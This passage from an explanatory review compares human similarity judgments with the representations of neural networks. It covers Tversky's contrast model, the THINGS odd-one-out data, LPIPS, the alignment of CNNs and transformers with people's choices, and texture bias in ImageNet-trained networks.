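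Marjieh and colleagues also asked 2,406 people to generalise from one item to another, such as judging how likely an animal is to have a (fictitious) enzyme if another animal has it. The exponential curve again fitted best, but it beat the straight line by only about two percentage points. The answers correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise explains part of the low correlation for vegetables, since two random halves of those answers correlated at only 0.19.

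A map with a few dimensions may not suit complex images. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) derives a version of Shepard's law of generalization that does not need such a map. It defines the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns the representation of one into that of the other.

### Tversky's objections

The distance between two items must be the same in both directions, and it can't be longer than a route through a third item (the triangle inequality). The distance from any item to itself must be 0, so all items are equally close to themselves. Tversky argued that human similarity judgments break these rules.

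His main evidence was that similarity judgments depend on the direction of the comparison. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. When two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. The effect also occurs with visual material. For 16 pairs of geometric figures, people rated the less regular or simpler figure as more similar to its partner than the partner was to it. In the letter experiment, people mistook a letter for a standard letter that contained all its strokes (F for E, for example) in 17.1% of trials, and made the reverse mistake in 12.4%.

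The triangle inequality is harder to test because a rating scale has no natural zero. Tversky adapted an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If the dissimilarities are 2, 3 and 9, the inequality fails, because 2 + 3 is less than 9. But adding 4 to every number gives 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality holds. Tversky accepted that such examples do not refute the inequality, but they make it a doubtful foundation for models of similarity.

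Similarity judgments also depend on which other items are present. Tversky showed people a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three others was most like it. When the choices were one frowning and two smiling faces, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose one of the smiling faces. When a second frowning face replaced the other smiling one, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the remaining smiling face. Replacing one drawing reversed which of the other two people chose more often, probably because it changed how they grouped the set.

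Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. In his contrast model, $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Shared features raise similarity, and features that belong to only one item lower it. If people attend more to the item they are asking about, then $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. An E has all three strokes of an F plus one more. With $\theta = 1$ and each stroke counting 1, the similarity of F to E is $3 - \beta$ and that of E to F is $3 - \alpha$, which is lower.

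The model also explains how people can judge one pair both more similar and more different than another. In one experiment, 67% of one group judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so that pair had more shared features and more distinctive ones. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argue more generally that similarity is useful as an explanation only if one can specify the respects in which two things are similar.

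### Nearest neighbours

Amos Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson described another test of spatial models in *Nearest neighbor analysis of psychological spaces* (1986). If people judge the similarities among the word "fruit" and the names of twenty fruits, they may judge each name to be closer to "fruit" than to any other name, making "fruit" the nearest neighbour of all twenty.

A flat map cannot show this. If points A and B both have F as their nearest neighbour, then AB is at least as long as the other two sides of triangle ABF, so the angle at F is at least 60 degrees. Only six such angles fit around F, so at most six points can share a nearest neighbour (five if there are no ties). In any number of dimensions, the limit is the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping equal balls that can touch a central one, and it applies however many points there are (*Maximizing the Maximum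 Degree*, 2024). The kissing number is 2 on a line, 12 in three dimensions and 24 in four, so the twenty fruits need at least four dimensions.

Points scattered at random are much less concentrated than this limit allows. Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, measure centrality by counting how many points have each item $i$ as their nearest neighbour and averaging the squared counts. For random points along a line, each of an item's two neighbours has an even chance of having that item as its nearest neighbour, so the average is 1.5. In the fruit example, "fruit" has a count of 20 and one other item has a count of 1, so the average is 401/21, or about 19.

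Tversky and Hutchinson applied such tests to 100 data sets. Most perceptual data stayed within the bound for randomly scattered points, while many conceptual data sets exceeded it, especially those that included a category name along with its members. The objection is therefore weaker for pictures than for words. It also does not restrict a CNN layer with thousands of dimensions, because the kissing number there is very large.

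### Replies in defence of distance

Tversky himself considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings. Defenders of spatial models have kept the distances and added ways to handle asymmetry. Rodgers and Thompson review several of these in *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling*. The simplest is to average the values for the two directions and treat the difference as error, as Tversky and Hutchinson did with 39 of their data sets. Other methods give each item its own constant, such as a bias towards choosing it as a response.

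Carol Krumhansl's distance-density model (1978) adds the number of neighbours around each item. If $\delta$ measures how crowded an item's surroundings are, the dissimilarity of $x$ to $y$ is

$$\tilde d(x,y) = d(x,y) + a\,\delta(x) + b\,\delta(y).$$

If two items are 3 apart, with one in a crowded area ($\delta = 4$) and the other in a sparse area ($\delta = 1$), then $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$ give a dissimilarity of 5.25 from the crowded item to the isolated one and 4.5 in the other direction.

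Context can enter as attention, which stretches some dimensions of the map and shrinks others:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_m w_m (x_m - y_m)^2}.$$

On the map of cats and cushions, the striped cat's nearest neighbour is the plain cat, at a distance of 3. If a task makes people attend to pattern, so that the weight on pattern rises from 1 to 4, that distance doubles to 6 even though the coordinates stay the same. The striped cushion, still 4 away, becomes the nearest neighbour.

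These additions work, but each one brings more free parameters, and the distances alone no longer predict the judgments. RSA tables usually keep only one value per pair, so they leave out any effect of direction. They also cover only the context that the task created.

### Barely visible differences and the layout of categories

People can tell two shades of grey apart only if the difference is large enough. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that people detect reliably, often defined as the change they get right 75% of the time when they have to choose which of two images contains it. In the standard model of this task, each image produces an internal signal with random noise. If $d'$ is the difference between the signals in units of the noise, the proportion of correct choices is

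$$P = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 1 gives 76% correct, 3 gives 98% and 5 gives 99.98%. Beyond that point, people are always right, so the task cannot show that a cat is more like a dog than like a cushion.

Ratings have the opposite limit, because people give nearly the same low rating to all pairs that are very different. On the exponential curve that Marjieh and colleagues fitted for fruits, predicted similarity falls by 0.46 over the first 0.2 units of distance, but only by 0.03 between 0.8 and 1.0. People would probably also count a photograph of an apple and a slightly brighter copy as the same apple, even if they can see the difference when they look for it.

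Small and large differences therefore need separate measurements, and good agreement on one scale doesn't guarantee agreement on the other. Near the threshold, judgments depend on how visible a change is, for instance in contrast or edge position. Between objects, they also depend on what people know about the objects. A similarity space fitted to ratings of whole objects doesn't determine which small changes people would notice, and adding up just-noticeable steps between a cat and a cushion doesn't necessarily give the dissimilarity that people report.

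### The THINGS data

The largest data set on the similarity of objects comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from animals to tools. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, collected about 1.5 million choices of the odd one out among three objects, and used them to find the properties people rely on when they judge similarity. The data set has since grown to 4.7 million choices. That is less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a model has to predict the rest.

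In the model, each object $i$ has a list of weights $x_i$, one for each dimension, and none of them is negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, $s_{ij} = \sum_m x_{im}x_{jm}$. The probability that people choose $k$ as the odd one out is

$$P(k\ \text{odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, animal and striped, with weights of (2, 1) for a cat, (2, 0) for a dog and (0, 2) for a striped cushion. The similarities are 4 for cat and dog, 2 for cat and cushion, and 0 for dog and cushion. People should pick the cushion as the odd one out 87% of the time, the dog 12% and the cat 2%. Training adjusts the weights to predict people's actual choices, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero.

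Since no weight is negative, objects in this model are similar only through properties they share, as in the first term of Tversky's contrast model. Unlike in a distance model, objects can differ in their similarity to themselves, which is 5 for the cat and 4 for the dog, and an object with large weights can be the most similar one to any number of others. The measure is still symmetric.

Hebart and colleagues found 49 dimensions that appeared consistently when they repeated the fitting. Many had obvious interpretations, such as animal-related, food-related, metallic or round. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) applied a newer fitting method to the 4.7 million choices and found 68. These capture 83% of the variance in similarity between images, or 91% of what the noise ceiling allows. The number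 of dimensions depends on the amount of data and the method, so it is not a count of the properties in people's minds.

Two independent raters judged most of the 68 dimensions to be about meaning, and far fewer to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. The design may contribute to this, because three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually belong to different categories. The choices therefore mainly reflect the broad structure of similarity and contain little information about how people compare similar objects, such as two cups.

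### Human judgments and the inferior temporal cortex

Mur and colleagues compared their arrangements of 96 objects with fMRI responses to the same photographs in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of four people. The rank correlation between the two tables of dissimilarities was 0.39. Early visual cortex, other areas of the ventral stream and the computational models they tested, which predated modern CNNs, all matched the arrangements less well than IT did.

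Both the judgments and IT separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces from bodies. They also correlated among animate objects alone (0.34) and among inanimate objects alone (0.19). For pairs of one animate and one inanimate object, the correlation was −0.16, so IT did not predict which of these pairs people consider more alike.

The judgments also strongly separated humans from other animals, and artificial objects from natural ones, divisions that were weak in IT. The animate–inanimate and face–body divisions explained more of the variance in IT than in the judgments. Human IT resembled monkey IT more than it resembled human judgments, even after Mur and colleagues added noise to equalise the data sets. They suggest that IT has evolved to detect distinctions that matter to all primates, and that other brain systems add more recent ones, such as the distinction between tools and plants.

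Part of the gap between IT and the judgments may come from the task, though. People arranging 96 pictures on one screen may sort them into groups they can name, and might rely less on such groups when rating two pictures at a time.

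## How closely network similarity matches human judgments

The activations of a CNN trained to name objects predict human similarity judgments fairly well, even though its training data include no such judgments. How well they do so depends on the kind of judgment, the layer, the training, and whether researchers first adjust the network's features to fit human data.

### The first comparisons with ratings

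In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) used six sets of 120 photographs, showing animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mix of subjects. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10, with ten ratings per pair. The researchers also measured similarity in four CNNs trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet). They took each network's activations in the last hidden layer, put all units on a common scale, and computed the inner product of the activations for two images by multiplying each unit's two values and adding up the results.

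VGG matched people's similarity ratings best, though the other networks did nearly as well. It explained 58% of the variance in the ratings of animals but only 19% for furniture. People's ratings of the animals also formed tight groups with an intuitive family structure, while the network's similarities did not. The researchers tested every layer of AlexNet and found that the match improved with depth up to the last hidden layer, then fell for the class probabilities.

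BiGAN, a network trained without labels to generate ImageNet pictures, matched the human ratings less well than hand-designed features from before deep learning.

### Reweighting the features

Peterson and colleagues then gave each feature $k$ a weight, so that the similarity of images $x$ and $y$ became

$$s(x,y) = \sum_k w_k x_k y_k.$$

In the earlier example of a network with one feature for stripes and one for animals, the values were (10, 1) for the cat, (0, 1) for the dog and (10, 0) for the cushion. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the similarity of cat and cushion is 100 and that of cat and dog is 1. A weight of 0.01 on stripes and 5 on animals changes these to 1 and 5, so the cat is now more similar to the dog than to the cushion.

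The weights come from a linear regression that predicts the ratings from the products $x_k y_k$. VGG's layer has 4,096 features, so the researchers penalised large weights to limit overfitting. They tested the result on pairs left out of the fit. The table gives the share of variance explained by VGG, next to the reliability of the ratings.

| Photographs | Reliability of ratings | Raw features | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new images |
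|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The reweighted features predict the ratings of new pairs almost as well as the reliability of those ratings allows. But each image in a new pair also appeared in about 99 of the pairs used for fitting, so the weights could adapt to particular photographs. The last column shows results from a stricter test on new images. Only about two fifths of the improvement remains in that test, averaged over the six sets.

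The weights also transferred poorly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variance for animals, far less than the raw features did. But weights fitted to all six sets together raised the explained variance from 30% to 60%.

Peterson and colleagues also fitted weights to five sets at a time and reported scores of 0.53 to 0.63 for generalising to the sixth. The 0.63 for fruits is surprisingly high, since it exceeds both the reliability of the fruit ratings and the 0.53 achieved by weights fitted to fruits. The lowest score is for leaving out animals, otherwise the easiest set. This pattern would make sense if the scores were for the five fitted sets rather than the sixth, so they are weak evidence of transfer.

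A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers took 120 new images of each kind, grouped them into categories using either the raw or the reweighted similarities, and had people learn the categories by trial and error. People learned the categories more easily when they were based on the reweighted similarities. With the hand-designed features, reweighting made the categories harder to learn.

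### What a fitted map can show

If reweighted features predict people's judgments about new images, the layer must contain the information people use, or something closely correlated with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. As with the encoding models of brain responses, a good fit does not show that this information has the same importance in the network as it does for people.

A more flexible map replaces the separate feature weights with a full matrix $W$ that mixes features before comparing them, so that $s(x,y) = (Wx)\cdot(Wy)$. For 4,096 features, this matrix has almost 17 million entries. If the activations of 120 images are linearly independent, as they usually are in so many dimensions, some $W$ reproduces any possible table of inner products exactly, even one computed from random points. A good fit to the images used to choose $W$ is therefore no evidence that the network's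 features match human judgments, and the map has to be tested on new images.

Peterson and colleagues liken reweighting to attention. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs features that separate fruit from trucks, but these help little in comparing two fruits, so a person would probably attend to different features. If reweighting works like attention, the weights should change with the set of images. The poor transfer between sets is consistent with this, but it would also occur if 120 images were too few to determine 4,096 weights, which is the explanation the researchers give.

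Which score to use depends on the purpose. A psychologist who needs a substitute for human ratings can use fitted features, but only the raw features are available when a prototype network's decisions are explained by its own distances.

### Feature models and category models

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared the networks with models built from words to find out what the networks lacked. The study used Mur and colleagues' arrangements from 16 people, limited to 92 of the photographs. Fifteen other people listed each object's visible features, such as "eye" or "red", and the categories it belonged to, such as "face" or "animal". Another 14 people judged which labels applied to each picture. Merging labels that nearly always occurred together left 120 features and 114 categories.

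The researchers fitted weights for each model and for each layer of AlexNet and the 16-layer VGG, using 84 images at a time and predicting the dissimilarities among the other eight. In both networks, the last layer matched human judgments best. It beat the models based on colour, texture or contour, and AlexNet's last layer also beat the model with all the visible features. But the category models, except one that used only very specific categories such as "great dane", beat every layer of both networks. Adding late network layers to the full category model did not improve it.

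VGG matched human similarity judgments no better than AlexNet, although its error rate on ImageNet was about half as high (7.4% against 15.4%, counting a classification as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses).

The comparison favours the category models because people wrote the labels while looking at the same pictures, and 15 of the 16 people who arranged the photographs said they had sorted them by category. The category models can't process a new photograph until someone labels it. They show what the networks were missing, but not how a system could extract it from pixels.

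### Distorted patches and LPIPS

Similarity between two versions of the same picture is a different problem. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgments on 64×64-pixel patches. In the main task, people saw an original patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and errors made by neural networks. Separate test sets used the output of real image software, such as programs that sharpen or colour pictures. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to limit the influence of what the pictures showed.

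Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares activations in several layers of a CNN, such as the five convolutional layers of AlexNet:

$$D(a,b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\sum_{c} w_{lc}^2\,\big(a^{\,l}_{pc} - b^{\,l}_{pc}\big)^2.$$

Here $a^{\,l}_{pc}$ is the activation that patch $a$ produces in channel $c$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, and $b^{\,l}_{pc}$ is the same for patch $b$. LPIPS first scales the list of channel activations at each position to length 1. It then multiplies the difference between the patches in each channel by a weight $w_{lc}$, squares the results and adds them across channels, averages over the $N_l$ positions and sums over the layers. If a layer has two channels with activations of (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for a copy, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08. A copy with activations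 of (6, 8) has a distance of 0 from the original, because scaling removes differences in overall strength.

The formula always compares the same position in both patches, so even a small shift adds to the distance.

A measure's score on each comparison is the percentage of people who agree with its result. If four of five people prefer the first copy, a measure that rates that copy as closer to the original scores 80%. A person who picks the first copy with 80% probability scores $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ on average, so the human score in the table is not an upper limit. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

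| Measure | All test sets | Artificial distortions | Real image software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.9% | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| SSIM (a hand-designed measure) | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| CNN with random weights | 64.3% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| BiGAN | 68.4% | 76.4% | 64.4% |
| VGG | 67.0% | 75.7% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% | 76.8% | 65.0% |
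| AlexNet with fitted channel weights | 69.8% | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet with all weights fine-tuned | 69.7% | 80.6% | 64.3% |

AlexNet was not trained on human similarity judgments, but it closes about half of the gap between how well pixel distance matches them and how well people do. The untrained CNN closes only about a tenth of the gap, so the convolutional architecture contributes little before training. Because all the networks compared are convolutional, the comparison cannot show whether a trained network without built-in locality would do as well.

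Fitting one weight for each channel (1,152 weights in AlexNet) improves the match a little further. About 80% of the fitted weights in the first layer are zero, compared with 28% in the fifth, so the fitted measure leaves out most of the earliest features. Fine-tuning the entire network raises the score on the distortions it was trained on but lowers it on distortions produced by real software. Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether two briefly shown patches were the same or different. Across the measures they tested, scores on this task correlated at 0.93 with scores on the first task.

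BiGAN did nearly as well as AlexNet at judging distortions, despite its poor match with Peterson and colleagues' ratings. The two studies used different activations from the network, but the contrast suggests that judging distortions requires less specific training than judging whether two animals are alike. According to *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), middle layers of small networks best match judgments about distorted copies, while the final layers best match judgments about different objects.

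Later measures changed the features or the training. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) describes DISTS, which adds a comparison of texture based on spatial averages, and PIM, which learns from neighbouring video frames instead of labels.

### Architecture, size, data and objective

The early studies used a few CNNs trained on the same images, so they gave little evidence about what produces a good match. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested more than 70 networks on the odd-one-out choices from THINGS. For each triplet, they found the pair of images with the highest cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling each activation list to length 1) and treated the remaining image as the network's choice. If the cat and the cushion form the closest pair, the network's odd one out is the dog. Random guessing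 would match people's choices 33.3% of the time, and because people disagree with one another, no model can exceed about 67.2%.

The researchers also fitted a full matrix $W$ to the human choices for some of the objects, then tested it on triplets made entirely of other objects. The table shows agreement with people for some of the networks.

| Network | Training | Raw | With fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
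| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, cosine version of the objective | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels, SimCLR | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels, Barlow Twins | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels, jigsaw puzzles | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 38.3% | 50.5% |
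| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, a larger version | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The training objective has a large effect. The five ResNet-50s have the same layers, but their raw scores range from 39.6% to 52.8%. SimCLR trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of a picture and different activations to different pictures. Barlow Twins does not explicitly contrast different pictures. It produces a better ImageNet classifier than SimCLR (71.8% against 69.7%) but matches people less well. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues conclude that contrasting different images improves the match with human similarity judgments.

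Size and classification accuracy matter much less. VGG networks with 11, 13 and 16 layers all have raw scores of about 52%, and the researchers found no relation between the number of parameters and the match. Across all the networks, accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). It was a much better predictor of performance (0.70) on a similar task whose answers came from the broad class labels of CIFAR-100, so the odd-one-out format does not explain the weak correlation with human judgments.

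To isolate the effect of architecture, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared 16 networks trained with the same objective. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%, but with a fitted map they all scored between 55.0% and 56.1%, and their raw scores were also similar. The researchers conclude that architecture has essentially no effect. This conclusion is too broad where locality is concerned, because all 16 networks are convolutional. They differ in depth, width and connections, but all assume locality.

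Five of the study's transformers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes have raw scores between 37% and 42%, well below the CNNs, but their training methods also differed. CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with their captions, allows a closer comparison because its convolutional and transformer versions were trained with the same data and objective. With a fitted linear map, the five convolutional versions score between 59.9% and 61.1%, and the three transformers between 60.5% and 60.7%. So built-in locality made no visible difference to the information that a linear map could recover, though the raw distances might still differ.

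Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets matched people's choices better. With a fitted map, the networks trained on captions and the ViT trained on 3 billion images all scored between 60% and 61.5%, compared with at most about 57% for those trained on ImageNet. But the caption datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images with no clear difference in score, so the researchers doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap. A model fitted directly to people's choices reaches 64%.

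The source of the training images can matter as well as their number. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection designed to resemble what people see in daily life, matched human similarity judgments less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

All these patterns also appeared in two sets of pictures that people had arranged on a screen. The match varied by concept. Networks represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly, even with a fitted map.

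### The same choice for different reasons

An overall score doesn't show which image properties produced it, so Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16 like a participant in the THINGS experiment. They computed its odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, then fitted the same kind of model that produced the 68 human dimensions. The network's choices gave 70 dimensions, and the resulting human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55.

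The two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic (about meaning) but classed far more of the network's dimensions as visual or mixed. The researchers found the same difference in ResNet-50, DenseNet, CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained with Barlow Twins. Within VGG-16, the share of visual dimensions was largest in the early layers and smallest in the penultimate layer, which also matched people best.

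Some human and network dimensions were closely related, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. One pair seemed to represent animals, but the network's version gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to find which dimensions each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out, but their choices depended on different dimensions. Some of the agreement in odd-one-out scores is therefore coincidental and may not hold for pictures where visual and semantic cues point to different answers.

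The original task asked people to focus on the objects, which could have made them rely on meaning. To check this, Mahner and colleagues asked a new group to consider the entire image in 300 triplets. This group's choices agreed with those of a group told to focus on the objects as closely as the noise in the data allowed.

### Fine-tuning on human similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether the match depends on how different the objects are. They collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, Levels, with three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain objects from broadly different categories, fine triplets contain objects from one category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the networks, before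 and after fine-tuning on human-like similarity.

| Triplets | Agreement among people | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before fine-tuning, a ViT trained to classify images scored only 36.1% on coarse triplets, barely above chance, while the classifiers were close to human agreement at category boundaries. This is partly because classification rewards a network for separating lizards from everything else, but not for placing them nearer to fish than to fruit. In the unadjusted ViT, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

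THINGS has too few images for direct fine-tuning. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful models quickly overfit to them and lose other skills. The researchers worked around this in three steps:

1. They kept a large pretrained network, SigLIP, fixed and fitted a small linear map on top of it to the THINGS choices. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, against a ceiling of 66.7%.
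2. They sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters using the teacher's features, drew triplets with the help of the clusters, and recorded how strongly the teacher favoured each possible answer. The result, AligNet, contains millions of simulated judgments.
3. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, including its uncertainty.

The largest gains from fine-tuning were on the coarse triplets, where the networks scored higher than the level of agreement among people. This is possible because the score measures agreement with the majority, and individuals often disagree with the majority. On fine triplets, fine-tuning helped most networks, but none scored above 62.9%, which DINOv1 had already reached before fine-tuning.

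The improvement extended beyond the odd-one-out task to ratings and picture arrangements. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

Fine-tuning moved pictures of the same basic category closer together and pictures from different broad categories further apart. The fine-tuned networks also classified images better from a single labelled example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

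These results bear on locality because the networks in these tests are vision transformers, according to the preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Poor agreement on broad categories therefore occurs without convolution, and extra training can largely remove it without changing the architecture. This makes the training objective a likely cause of the mismatch in CNNs, but doesn't prove it. The results also don't show that ordinary training could produce the human structure, since here that structure came from human choices, passed on through the teacher.

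### Vision-language models

Learning from captions seems to bring networks closer to human judgments, though the match is still incomplete. CLIP and similar networks were among the best in the 2022 comparison with a fitted map, and Mahner and colleagues found a weaker preference for visual dimensions in CLIP than in the other networks they tested. The layer that best matches people may also differ between networks. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, every CNN matched human behaviour best at its final layer, while transformers trained on pictures and text did so at middle layers. Comparing only final layers could therefore underestimate how well such transformers match people.

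Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also tested two multimodal chatbots, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels triplets. Both did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks that had not been fine-tuned, but substantially worse than the fine-tuned ones. Google has since replaced both models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

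## Local detail, texture and whole shape

People and VGG-16 often pick the same odd one out in the THINGS task but rely on different properties. One likely reason is that they use visual evidence at different scales. An elephant differs from a cat in both outline and skin, and a patch of skin a few dozen pixels wide is enough to tell them apart.

Convolution makes local patches easier to use than an object's outline. Because of weight sharing, one photograph of wrinkled skin supplies many examples of the pattern. Only units with very wide receptive fields can respond to the whole outline, and the outer pixels of those fields have little influence. If patches are enough to name the objects in a training set, the training objective does little to make a network use anything larger.

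### Networks limited to small patches

To find out how far patches alone can go, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use anything else. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters in place of most of the 3×3 filters, which keeps the receptive field of every unit to at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network averages that evidence over all $N$ patches:

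$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(x_p).$$

Here $f(x_p)$ is the list of features for patch $p$, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. BagNets are named after the "bag of words", which describes a document by its word counts and ignores word order. A BagNet likewise ignores the positions of its patches, so an image of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

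A BagNet using patches of 17×17 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about as often as AlexNet. With 33×33 patches, this rose to 87.6%. Some of the evidence the networks used had little to do with the object. The most informative patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

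Classifying ImageNet pictures therefore requires very little knowledge of whole shapes, but an ordinary CNN might still use that knowledge. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering parts of a picture. Suppose that covering a bicycle's wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 2 and covering its saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, covering both lowers it by exactly 3 if the parts are far enough apart. A network that needs the wheel and saddle together would lose most of its evidence if either were covered, so the two separate losses would add up to more than the joint loss. In VGG-16, the separate losses nearly added up to the joint loss for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. The difference was larger in deeper and more accurate networks.

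VGG-16 also classified 79.4% of pictures correctly after an algorithm had scrambled their layout while keeping their texture statistics, compared with 90.1% of the originals. People found the scrambled pictures much harder to classify. But the algorithm doesn't work well for ResNets, so the comparison with a bag of patches fits VGG-16 better than later CNNs.

### Shape against texture

The best-known evidence that CNNs favour local detail comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). The study used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give objects the wrong texture. One image shows a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, without being told to favour shape or texture. Four CNNs classified the same images.

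The measure, called shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The measure leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture, and there can be many of these. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) repeated the test with its own ResNet-50. The model's answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time, the texture 48.4% and neither about 40%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%.

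To test whether the architecture causes the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues made a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
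| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet with 33×33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet with 17×17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet with 9×9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

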